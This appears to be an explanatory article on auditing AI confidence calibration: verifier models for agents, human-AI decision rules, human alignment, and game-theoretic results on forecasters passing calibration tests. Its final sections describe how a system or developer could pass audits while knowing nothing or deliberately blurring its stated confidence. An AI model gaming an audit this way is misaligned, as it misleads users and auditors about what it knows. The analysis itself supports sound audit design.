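| Chains of tool calls (NESTFUL) | 0.643 | 0.620 |
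| Tool calls with a required value missing | 0.573 | 0.528 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 0.733 | 0.715 |

The second model helped most with programming, where the agent's own confidence was little better than chance. On database queries, the agent's confidence did about as well as the second model, and the small difference could be due to chance. Both results come from a large second model. With a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, the AUC for database queries was only 0.685, below the agent's own. Across five sets of tasks that Zhao and colleagues pooled, the smaller model's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by an average of just 0.02.

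Part of the advantage comes from reading probabilities directly. Zhao and colleagues kept the same second model but replaced the confidence score it stated in words with the probability it assigned to its verdict, and the AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six task sets. Asking the agent repeatedly was a poor alternative for the two agents they studied most, because those agents gave the same instruction about 95% of the time even when it was wrong.

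The signals can also help decide which actions a person should review. If the user accepts only the half of the actions that the second model rates highest, the accuracy of the accepted actions rises from 69% to 74% on one set of tool-use tasks and from 37% to 52% on another. The gains were larger when Zhao and colleagues planted one error in each task. In one case, accuracy rose from 54% to 84%. When a reviewer could check only one instruction per task, choosing it by the ranking fixed the planted error 92% of the time, compared with 42% for choosing at random. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's natural ones, so the smaller gains are a better guide to ordinary use.

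Zhao and colleagues also showed the score to the agent as it worked. On 193 command-line tasks, this raised its success rate from 40% to 52%. The rate was 44% with random numbers presented as confidence scores, so the real scores provided useful information. On 417 app tasks, success rose from 59% to 73%, but random numbers did just as well. A likely reason is that failures in the apps usually produce an error message that already identifies the problem, while a faulty command often returns a believable wrong result. Without the random numbers, both experiments would have looked like evidence for the method.

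A low score doesn't prove that an action is wrong, because a correct but unusual action can also look improbable. On some tasks, teacher forcing gave wrong actions higher scores than right ones. Zhao and colleagues had to use graded examples to learn whether a high score was a good or bad sign, and they warn against applying the answer to another kind of task. Even where high scores usually go to right actions, a high score doesn't prove that an action is correct, since two models trained on similar text may have learned the same error.

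The signals also only rank actions. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in a set of actions and the second model's average verdict is 70%. This gap shows that the agent is overconfident by 20 points only if the second model is well calibrated, and the auditor needs graded answers to establish that. A second model can therefore reduce the number of graded answers an auditor needs, but the auditor will still need some. Zhao and colleagues also limit their claims to actions that someone could judge by reading the request and the tool descriptions, which excludes many of the questions that are too hard for human experts.

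### Grading easier questions

An auditor who can't grade the hard questions might grade easier ones and assume that the calibration table still applies to the hard ones. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with two sets of math problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of the easier set and 35% of the harder one, while Qwen3-4B solved 94% and 70%. The paper measured confidence by the token probabilities of the final answer, recalibrated it using graded answers from one set, and applied the correction to the other.

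| ECE on the harder problems | No correction | Correction from easier problems | Correction from harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The correction from the easier problems helped but left most of the error. Llama's results point to a possible reason, which is that its average confidence fell only from about 99% on the easier problems to about 97% on the harder ones. An auditor who saw only the easier set would take this near-certainty to mean a roughly 82% chance of being right, but on the harder set the chance was about 35%.

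Corrections can also do harm in the other direction. The same method, fitted on the harder problems, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on the easier ones from 0.17 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.06 to 0.30 for Qwen. A user who relied on the corrected confidence scores would reject many good answers.

A few graded hard answers may be worth more to an auditor than many graded easy ones. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded examples from the right set of problems were often enough for a substantial improvement, and that the hard set needed fewer than the easy sets. A model makes more mistakes on hard problems, so a small sample of them contains more of the confident errors needed to fit the correction. Fifty answers are too few to distinguish 85% accuracy from 90%, but easily enough to show that accuracy is far below 97%.

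When the auditor can't grade any hard answers, overconfidence on easy ones is still a useful warning. People tend to become more overconfident as questions get harder, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect, and GPT-4o did the same in Chhikara's tests. A system that is overconfident on easy questions is therefore probably even more so on hard ones, but one that is well calibrated on easy questions may still be overconfident on hard ones.

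Training may carry over somewhat better than a calibration table does. *CALIBER* reports that training a model's confidence on mathematics also improved its calibration on graduate-level science and trivia questions, though some miscalibration remained. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, most of which it got wrong. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable improvement when a method for reading confidence from a model's internal activity was transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Even when training improves calibration on hard questions, users can't tell from that improvement how often the model's "90%" answers to those questions are correct.

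An auditor could instead grade questions at several levels of difficulty and use the trend to predict accuracy on questions nobody can grade. If a system's "90%" answers are right 92% of the time on easy questions, 85% on moderate ones and 76% on hard ones, its accuracy on even harder questions will probably be below 76%. How far below depends on how difficult those questions are, which is hard to measure without answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty from the responses of thousands of language models to existing tests. This method requires knowing which responses were right, so it can rank graded questions by difficulty but can't place ungraded ones on the same scale.

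## Can an AI be well calibrated and still be little help?

Even if an auditor grades every answer and finds a system perfectly calibrated, the system's stated confidence may be of little use. It may hardly differ between right and wrong answers, or users may find it hard to combine with what they already know.

### The same number every time

As the first section showed, giving every answer a confidence of 65% would bring the example system's ECE to zero and slightly improve its Brier score. The table compares what users would earn with this constant figure and with the recalibrated system, which shows 75% on 600 answers and 50% on the other 400.

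| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Decision threshold | Payoff with 65% on every answer | Payoff with 75% and 50% | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 230 | 270 | 40 |
| 1.86 | 65% | 0 | 171 | 171 |
| 2 | 67% | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated and give the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from resolution. That difference matters only to users whose threshold lies between 50% and 75%, because everyone else would treat the two groups of answers the same way. If an auditor judged the system by its ECE or Brier score, and the developer responded by replacing the original 90% and 60% with a constant 65%, the system would score better but the user with L = 2 would lose 150 units.

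*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this distinction to DeGroot and Fienberg, who in 1983 separated calibration from "refinement", another name for resolution.

Real models can come close to the constant system. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, collected over 10,000 answers from a small Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Nearly all the questions came with a passage that contained the answer, and the model got about 80% right. Alves and Vermeersch compared the model's stated confidence with the score from a probe, a simple classifier they trained on graded answers to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right.

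| Source of the confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Overall accuracy on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

An auditor who looked only at the ECE would prefer the model's stated confidence to the probe. But a user who accepted every answer with a stated confidence above 50% would accept almost all of them, and 82% of those would be right. With the probe and the same cut-off, 95% of the accepted answers would be right, and the user would still accept 76% of all the right answers. A user who loses 9 units from each wrong answer would lose about 780 units per 1,000 answers using stated confidence, but gain about 320 using the probe. A stricter cut-off might reduce the loss, but the model used only eight different confidence values, so there are few cut-offs to choose from.

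Recalibration could lower the probe's ECE but could not give the model's own statements the resolution they lack. However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, and it did worse on other kinds. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, its AUC was only 0.62, and the sample was too small to show whether the probe did better or worse than asking the model to grade its own answers.

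### When to switch to the AI's answer

In the payoff tables, ignoring an answer earns nothing, but people often have their own answer and must choose between it and the AI's. Li and Steyvers model this choice for a user who wants to be right as often as possible. The user knows how often they are right without help, and how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. The switch point is the confidence at which the AI's accuracy equals the user's own. Above it, the user should take the AI's answer, and below it they should keep their own.

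Under this rule, a less accurate AI can help a user more than a more accurate one. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time, whatever the AI's confidence. With the example system, they should take the 600 answers that are right 75% of the time and use their own judgement on the other 400 questions, which gives 450 + 240 = 690 right answers. Suppose a rival AI is right on 68% of the questions but has the same confidence in every answer. The user should always take its answer, and gets 680 right. The example system is right on only 65% of the questions, but its confidence shows the user which ones they are better off answering themselves.

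In general, if the user is right with probability h,

accuracy together = h × (share of AI answers below the switch point) + (share of AI answers that are above it and right)

Li and Steyvers assume that, after a standard rescaling, the AI's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The result then depends only on h and on the AI's accuracy and AUC, which reflects how far apart the two curves are. The AI's calibration doesn't affect the result because this user already knows what each level of confidence means.

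Resolution stops mattering for a user who has nothing to contribute. In the model, someone who performs at chance should always take the AI's answer, so the most accurate AI is always the best one to use. Li and Steyvers illustrate this case with a user who is right only 1% of the time. But a person guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and would do better to guess whenever the AI's answer is less than 25% likely to be right, which can happen if the AI's resolution is very good.

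They tested the idea on 110 people, who each watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. For each animation, participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They then learned the right answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AI assistants. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for someone who is right 55% of the time without help, the participants' average.

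| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 0.66, people did better as its AUC rose. They did just as well with the assistant that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, and clearly better than with the three more accurate assistants whose AUC was 0.89 or lower. People came fairly close to the formula, although they fell somewhat short of it with three of the assistants. (They can also beat it, because their confidence in their own answers varied from one animation to the next and the formula treats it as fixed.)

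The largest gains came at an AUC that no language model reached in the tests described earlier, where AUCs for stated confidence were mostly between 0.55 and 0.87. Raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only 2 percentage points to people's final accuracy. More accurate models also tend to have better resolution. Across 102 versions of older open models, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and resolution on a reading test.

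Sometimes, though, a less accurate model can help users slightly more. In Sánchez's test of document search, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than Claude Fable 5, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. For a user who would be right 70% of the time alone, the formula gives about 80% with Fable 5 and 79% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

To decide when to switch from their own judgment to the AI's, users need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's, and an audit of the AI can't measure theirs. In a controlled experiment, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* found that among people of equal ability, AI help was worth more to those who judged their own ability accurately. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most.

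### When the user has a view of their own

The simple version of the formula treats the user's judgement as equally good whatever the AI's confidence. In practice, the user's judgement may be related to the AI's confidence in ways that make the two hard to combine.

Suppose an AI proposes fixes for a program, stating 90% confidence in 800 of them and 60% in the other 200. Before seeing the AI's confidence, a user judges each fix either plausible or doubtful.

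| AI's stated confidence | User's impression | Fixes | Right | Accuracy | Payoff from acting (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | plausible | 600 | 570 | 95% | 510 |
| 90% | doubtful | 200 | 150 | 75% | 50 |
| 60% | plausible | 100 | 40 | 40% | −80 |
| 60% | doubtful | 100 | 80 | 80% | 40 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 720 of the 800 fixes marked 90% are right, and 120 of the 200 marked 60%. The user's impression is also informative, because 87% of the fixes that look plausible are right, compared with 77% of those that look doubtful.

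But among the fixes marked 60%, the ones the user doubts are right twice as often as the ones the user finds plausible. This could happen if the AI's confidence falls either because a fix is unusual or because it may contain a subtle error. The user doubts fixes that look unusual, although most of them work. If a fix looks normal and the AI is still unsure, a subtle error is the more likely reason.

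Under a sensible-looking rule, a user who acts on one fix would also act on any other for which the AI's confidence and their own are at least as high. The best such rule is to act on everything marked 90%, which earns 560 units, compared with 520 for acting on every fix. The best possible rule, which few people would think of trying, earns 600 by also acting on the fixes marked 60% that look doubtful, while rejecting those marked 60% that look plausible.

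Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence rises with the true probability, but every monotone rule does worse than the best rule. A better AI model may not solve the problem, because in some of the cases they construct, the AI's confidence is already the exact probability given everything it can observe, and the trouble comes from what only the user can see.

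This doesn't contradict the theorem that perfect calibration leaves users with no regret, because that theorem covers people who rely on the AI's confidence alone. Such a user would earn 560 units here and couldn't earn more by using the AI's numbers differently. Only someone who combines the two sources correctly can earn the extra 40 units.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call monotone users rational, which is questionable, because a user who had seen the table above would be irrational to ignore the odd rule. Their result is better read as applying to people who haven't seen such a table. An ordinary confidence audit wouldn't give them one, because it averages over users' impressions.

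### Human alignment

A property called human alignment rules out such cases. An AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with a user's if the chance of being right never falls when both the AI's confidence and the user's stay the same or rise. The maximum alignment error is the largest such fall. In the example it is 0.40, because among fixes marked 60%, accuracy drops from 80% for the doubtful ones to 40% for the plausible ones.

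If alignment is perfect, some monotone rule is the best possible rule. If it isn't, the alignment error limits how far the best monotone rule can fall short of the best possible rule. For someone who gains 1 unit from a right answer and loses L from a wrong one, the limit per decision is (1 + 1.5L) times the alignment error. For the user in the example, the limit is 1.6 units per fix and the actual shortfall is 0.04, so the limit is very loose.

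A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, by calibrating the AI separately within each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would first ask whether the user finds a fix plausible or doubtful. Where it would have stated 90%, it would now state 95% for plausible fixes and 75% for doubtful ones. Where it would have stated 60%, it would now state 40% for plausible fixes and 80% for doubtful ones. The user could take each number at face value, act whenever it was above 67%, and earn the full 600 units.

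Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in real decisions by analysing 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made with AI advice. The four tasks were dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. The AI was almost perfectly aligned with people on the cities task and worst aligned on the census task, where the maximum error was about 0.30. People with advice predicted better than the AI alone only on the cities task. However, the tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution about the comparison.

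### A card game with a calibrated AI

The same researchers then varied alignment deliberately. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a first guess, saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could then change their guess. They played 24 rounds and won or lost a point in each. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each probability it stated, one kind of pile held a larger share of red cards than that and another held a correspondingly smaller share.

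About 300 participants played in three groups that differed in how the game chose the 21 visible cards. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. The third saw too few red cards when the pile held more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it held less. Their own impressions therefore tended to mislead them when the AI's figure was off. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the third group, compared with 0.06 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

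When people's first guess was the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third group. When their first guess was already the more likely colour, the AI misled people in the better-aligned groups 1 or 2 points more often.

An audit of average calibration would have missed the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the AI's ECE from the games played and found it was 0.036 in the worst-aligned group and 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two. These differences probably mean little, because the AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups by design, but an auditor who ranked the groups by ECE would have put the least helpful AI first.

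Alignment may not account for all of the 15 points. The groups saw different samples of cards, so their wrong first guesses also came in different rounds. The best monotone rule would have done almost equally well in all three groups, so the loss described by the theorem was small in this game. A fourth group provides a cleaner test, because its members saw the same misleading kind of sample as the third group, but the AI's numbers were corrected for each of four levels of the player's own confidence. The correction, which the researchers had calculated from the games of 302 other people, reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when people's first guess was the better one and weak otherwise.

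### Learning what the numbers mean

If every group had a good monotone rule available, people in the worst-aligned group may have had more trouble finding one. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studied how fast anyone could learn the best rule from experience.

If a user has four levels of confidence and an AI has 13, there are 52 combinations. Without any assumption about how the two are related, the user has to learn whether to act for each combination. With perfect alignment, the best rule is a single cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's own, so the user has only four cut-offs to learn. Every outcome also helps to locate a cut-off, whereas without alignment it provides information about only one combination.

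The gain is in the learner's total regret, the payoff lost over T decisions compared with using the best rule from the start. If H is the number of levels of user confidence and B the number of levels of AI confidence, then in the worst case any learner's regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret from growing faster than √(H × T × log T). This limit doesn't depend on B, so the AI can use a finer scale of confidence without making its users' task harder.

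Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this with learning programs on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Programs that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that treated each combination separately, even though alignment was never perfect. The exception was the census task, where accuracy did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. People may learn differently from the way these programs did. The programs also received the outcome of every case, whichever way they decided, whereas a programmer who ignores a proposed fix usually never learns whether it would have worked.

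### What to measure besides average calibration

Resolution is the cheapest addition to an audit, because it needs no further graded answers. With 1,000 answers like those in the example, an auditor can estimate the AUC to within about 0.04. The AUC averages over every possible cut-off, though, while each user cares about one. Alves and Vermeersch therefore also report the share of answers that a user could accept while keeping a chosen level of accuracy. For a target of 75%, this is 60% of the example system's answers, and none of them if the system states 65% every time. (A low figure doesn't show whether the system can't separate its answers any better or its developer has chosen to reveal less.)

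The auditor also needs to know how well users would do without the AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, however confident the AI is, gains nothing from the example system, because even its best answers are right only 75% of the time.

Measuring alignment takes more work, because the auditor has to record users' own confidence before they see the AI's, then publish the observed accuracy for each combination of the two. Four levels of user confidence and five of AI confidence make 20 combinations, which require 8,000 graded answers at 400 each. The result also depends on who the users are. Experienced programmers and beginners will doubt different fixes, so a table based on one group's confidence may mislead the other.

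No auditor can require a system to be calibrated in every group of questions. Matta and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated system is badly overconfident on the questions it gets wrong, since its accuracy there is zero. Users can't tell in advance which questions those are, so that group is no use to them. The groups worth auditing are those that users can recognise before they decide, for example by the topic of a question or their own first impression of the answer.

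## Can an AI pass the audit while telling users less than it knows?

Developers want their AI systems to pass audits, and they can adjust the confidence a system states until it does. The audits described so far don't account for this. Economists and statisticians have studied the same problem in human experts, usually weather forecasters. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain corresponds to an answer given with 80% confidence, and a rainy day corresponds to a right answer. These researchers have found that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test, and that one who knows a great deal can pass while withholding much of it.

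### Passing without any knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can stay calibrated whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

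The forecaster avoids this by choosing partly at random, so that Nature may know the odds of each forecast but not which one the forecaster will make. One method uses the record so far. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and it has rained on more than 40% of the "40%" days but on fewer than 50% of the "50%" days. The forecaster then picks between 40% and 50% at random. If it rains, a forecast of 40% makes the record worse and a forecast of 50% makes it better. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel out on average, whatever Nature does. There is always either such a pair of neighbouring levels or a level with a perfect record, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of the "0%" days or on more than 100% of the "100%" days.

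Good calibration does not prove knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that if rainy and sunny days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as one who is always right.

Checking for patterns that the forecaster has missed doesn't solve the auditor's problem. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and the forecaster says 50% every day. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) point out that this forecast is right on average over all days, odd days and even days. A check on the days that follow two dry ones would expose it. But they also report a theorem that an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy every check that a computer program could carry out, provided the forecaster sees each day's weather before making the next forecast.

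That condition rules out these strategies in most of the audits described so far. If an auditor gives an AI system 1,000 questions and grades all the answers afterwards, the system can't use the result of one question to adjust its confidence in the next. It can still pass without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It needs that figure in advance, but developers can usually get it from their own tests.

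The random strategy becomes possible when graded results arrive during use and the developer keeps adjusting the confidence that users see. Continuous monitoring is a good way to detect drift, but it also makes it easier for the developer to show calibrated confidence without knowing anything about individual answers.

### What it takes to catch an ignorant expert

Other tests besides calibration have this weakness. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) call a test manipulable if an expert who knows nothing can choose a theory at random and be likely to pass whatever happens. A theory here is a complete set of forecasts, one for every possible history of the weather. They also want a test that rarely fails an expert whose theory is true.

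Sandroni had proved in 2003 that these two aims conflict. A test is manipulable if it rarely fails an expert who gives the true probabilities, looks only at the forecasts actually made and ends after a fixed number of days. A one-day test, for example, has to pass an expert who says 50%, whether or not it rains, because 50% might be the true probability. An ignorant expert can therefore pass by saying 50%. For longer tests, the argument treats forecasting as a game against Nature and shows that Nature gains nothing by randomising. Whatever random strategy Nature used, a forecaster who knew it could state its probabilities, and the test would rarely fail them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because choosing at random among such tests is itself such a test.

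Olszewski and Sandroni avoid this problem by making the expert hand over the whole theory in advance, including the forecasts for weather that never happens. Their test has no chance of rejecting a true theory, and however an ignorant expert randomises, the expert is certain to fail on many sequences of weather. An AI system would be easier to test this way than a person, because an auditor can run copies of it on invented histories. But as Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, a test of this kind may need an extremely large number of days to catch an ignorant forecaster.

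The survey also describes a test that exploits limits on computing power. It treats the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by its possible factors, and fails any forecaster who didn't give a high probability to a correct factorisation before it appeared. An ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is so hard that much encryption relies on the difficulty. Faking knowledge can therefore take far more computation than testing for it, though few real audits involve questions like these.

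Payment can deter some charlatans that testing can't. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) considers experts who don't know the answer but can find out more. The expert receives a fee, names the outcome they think least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. In one example, a pilot study can reduce the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. Suppose the penalty is 80, the fee is 38 and the study costs 5. An expert who runs the study gains 38 − 30 − 5 = 3 on average, while a charlatan who thinks the two outcomes equally likely expects to lose 2 and should refuse the contract. But a charlatan who thinks one outcome is 75% likely expects to pay a penalty of only 20 on average, and will accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract attractive to every expert will fail to deter charlatans with certain beliefs.

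### Comparing forecasters with each other

Comparing two forecasters is easier than testing whether one of them knows anything. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Suppose it rains on 5 days out of 10. A forecaster who said 60% every day gave that sequence a probability of 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0008. One who said 10% every day gave it about 0.000006. Each forecaster's score is their share of the sum of these two probabilities, so the first scores about 99%. If the forecasts differ enough and one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the test will very probably pick out that forecaster within a fixed number of days.

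The winner may still be wrong, because if the true chance of rain was 50%, neither forecaster was calibrated. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks how often it rained for each combination of forecasts, such as the days when one expert said 60% and the other said 10%. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass, and an ignorant one tested alongside that expert will usually fail. But if none of the experts knows anything, they can all pass a comparative test without coordinating.

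*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) presents a contract that needs only one outcome, so it would also work for a one-off exam. Each expert receives a small bonus plus the amount by which their Brier score beats the other's. Ignorant experts who assume the worst will refuse the contract, because the rival might know the truth. The contract fails if two ignorant experts expect to give the same forecast, since both then collect the bonus. Two AI systems trained on similar data might well expect this without any agreement between their developers.

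An auditor with only one AI system to test can still compare the system's Brier score with the score it would get by giving every answer the same confidence, as in earlier sections. If the system's score is no better even after recalibration, the auditor has found no evidence that the system can tell its better answers from its worse ones.

### Passing while holding back

A forecaster who knows something has more options than one who knows nothing. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study a forecaster whose income depends on what the listener does, such as a financial analyst who earns commission on sales. The listener compares past forecasts with what happened. If the forecaster passes this check, the listener takes the next forecast at face value; otherwise, the forecaster incurs a penalty.

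In their example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. A truthful forecaster therefore says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. They compare this forecaster with two others over ten days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain |
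| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blurred | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It rained on four of the five days when the truthful forecaster said 80%, and on one of the five when they said 20%. The blurred forecasts match how often it rained equally well, with rain on three of the five "60%" days and two of the five "40%" days, so both forecasters pass. The extreme forecaster fails because it rained on only 80% of the "100%" days and on 20% of the "0%" days.

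Blurring gives the same forecast to days with different chances of rain. To keep the 60% and 40% forecasts calibrated in the long run, the forecaster would swap the labels on a third of each kind of day. The "60%" group would then contain two-thirds of the days with an 80% chance of rain and one-third of those with a 20% chance, so its average chance of rain would be 60%.

Jain and Perchet prove that, if the weather's statistical pattern doesn't change, a forecaster can depart from truthful forecasts and still pass a calibration test in the long run only by mixing them into groups and stating each group's average. Statisticians call the result a mean-preserving contraction, because the forecasts move closer together while their overall average stays the same. Every such contraction passes. In the example, a forecaster can pass by saying "50% every day", but not if it keeps saying anything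 above 80% or below 20%.

The next table shows the effect on users over 1,000 days. As before, acting gains 1 unit if it rains and loses L if it doesn't. The three users need a chance of rain above 50%, 70% and 90% before they act, so L is 1, about 2.33 and 9. The third row describes a forecaster who wants people to act as often as possible.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Payoff at 50% | Payoff at 70% | Payoff at 90% |
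|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | yes | 0.16 | 300 | 167 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | yes | 0.24 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Just over 70%, and 20% | yes | 0.19 | about 240 | about 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | no | 0.20 | 300 | 167 | −500 |

The blurred forecasts never exceed 60%, so the user who acts only above 70% never acts and gains nothing. The truthful forecasts would have brought this user 167 units.

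The forecaster in the third row says "just over 70%" on all 500 days with an 80% chance of rain and on almost 100 of the days with a 20% chance. It rains on about 420 of these nearly 600 days, so the forecasts are calibrated. The 70% user now acts on all of them instead of just the 500 and gains almost nothing, because the losses on the added days nearly cancel out the gains on the others.

The extreme forecaster fails the test but serves two of the three users as well as the truthful one does. The 100% and 0% forecasts still separate the wetter days from the drier ones, and a published calibration table would let everyone read them as 80% and 20%. No table can undo the blurring in the other rows. The Brier score partly reflects this difference, since the extreme forecasts score better than the 60% and 40% ones. But the user with the 90% threshold loses 500 units by believing the extreme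 forecasts, so the auditor has good reason to fail them.

Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that benefits from being vague. The market has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one day to the next, so truthful forecasts would be 95% or 5%. Vague forecasts make users spend more time on the platform looking for information, while precise ones improve its reputation. For some weightings of these two benefits, the platform does best by forecasting only 85% or 15%. When the true figure is 95%, it forecasts 85% eight times out of nine and 15% otherwise. The more the platform values its reputation, the more precise its best forecasts become.

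Users who judge a forecaster by experience alone can fare worse than those who rely on a calibration test. In another example from the same paper, the forecaster uses a "low" and a "high" label honestly for the first half of the time and then swaps them. Users who choose whichever action has the best total record are slow to notice, and for most of the second half they make choices that suit the forecaster. A running calibration test would detect the swap, because rain would become more frequent on "low" days.

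### Stiffer penalties may not bring out more information

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study what happens when a seller's reputation suffers in proportion to the gap between its claims and the truth. Their opening example is the property website Redfin, which labelled some houses "hot homes", meaning that they had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 hot homes in and around Chicago, and 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

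In their model, the seller earns 1 unit from every sale, whatever the product's quality. Suppose a quarter of the products are good, and a buyer gains 1 unit from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. If the seller said exactly which were good, buyers would buy those and gain 0.25 units per product on offer. The seller earns more by labelling all the good products and an equal number of bad ones "50% likely to be good". The label is accurate, but buyers gain nothing on average from following it.

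The penalty rate determines how often buyers can trust the label. Each additional bad product that gets the label costs the seller half the penalty rate and brings in a sale if the buyer buys. At a penalty rate of 1, buyers must therefore buy labelled products no more than half the time, or the seller would label too many bad ones. The seller then sells a quarter of its products. At a rate of 2, buyers can always follow the label and the seller sells half its products, but buyers are no better off than at a rate of 1.

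More generally, when a seller gains from every sale and buyers would not buy without further information, the seller's best outcome is calibrated and leaves buyers indifferent about buying. (The proof depends on how the penalty measures the gap, and for some measures the seller's best outcome is not calibrated.) A seller with more to lose from false claims is more credible, so it also gains from the penalty. In earlier economic models, very high penalties for lying led to full disclosure. Guo and Shmaya attribute the difference to what the seller can say. A seller who can only call a product good or bad has to reveal everything to avoid lying, but one who can state a probability can be both truthful and vague.

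Penalties can reduce the information people receive. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, distinguish between punishing literally untrue statements and punishing statements that leave the listener with a false belief. In their model, heavier penalties for literal untruth reduce exaggeration but make reports less informative, because the speaker sticks to official terms even when they describe the situation badly. Heavier penalties for creating false beliefs have the opposite effect.

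### Using up the allowance

Real audits allow some error, and a forecaster can exploit that as well. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) derives the predictions that most benefit a provider that must keep its expected calibration error below a limit. When the provider's gain depends only on how users respond to its predictions, the optimal predictions overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and are accurate in between.

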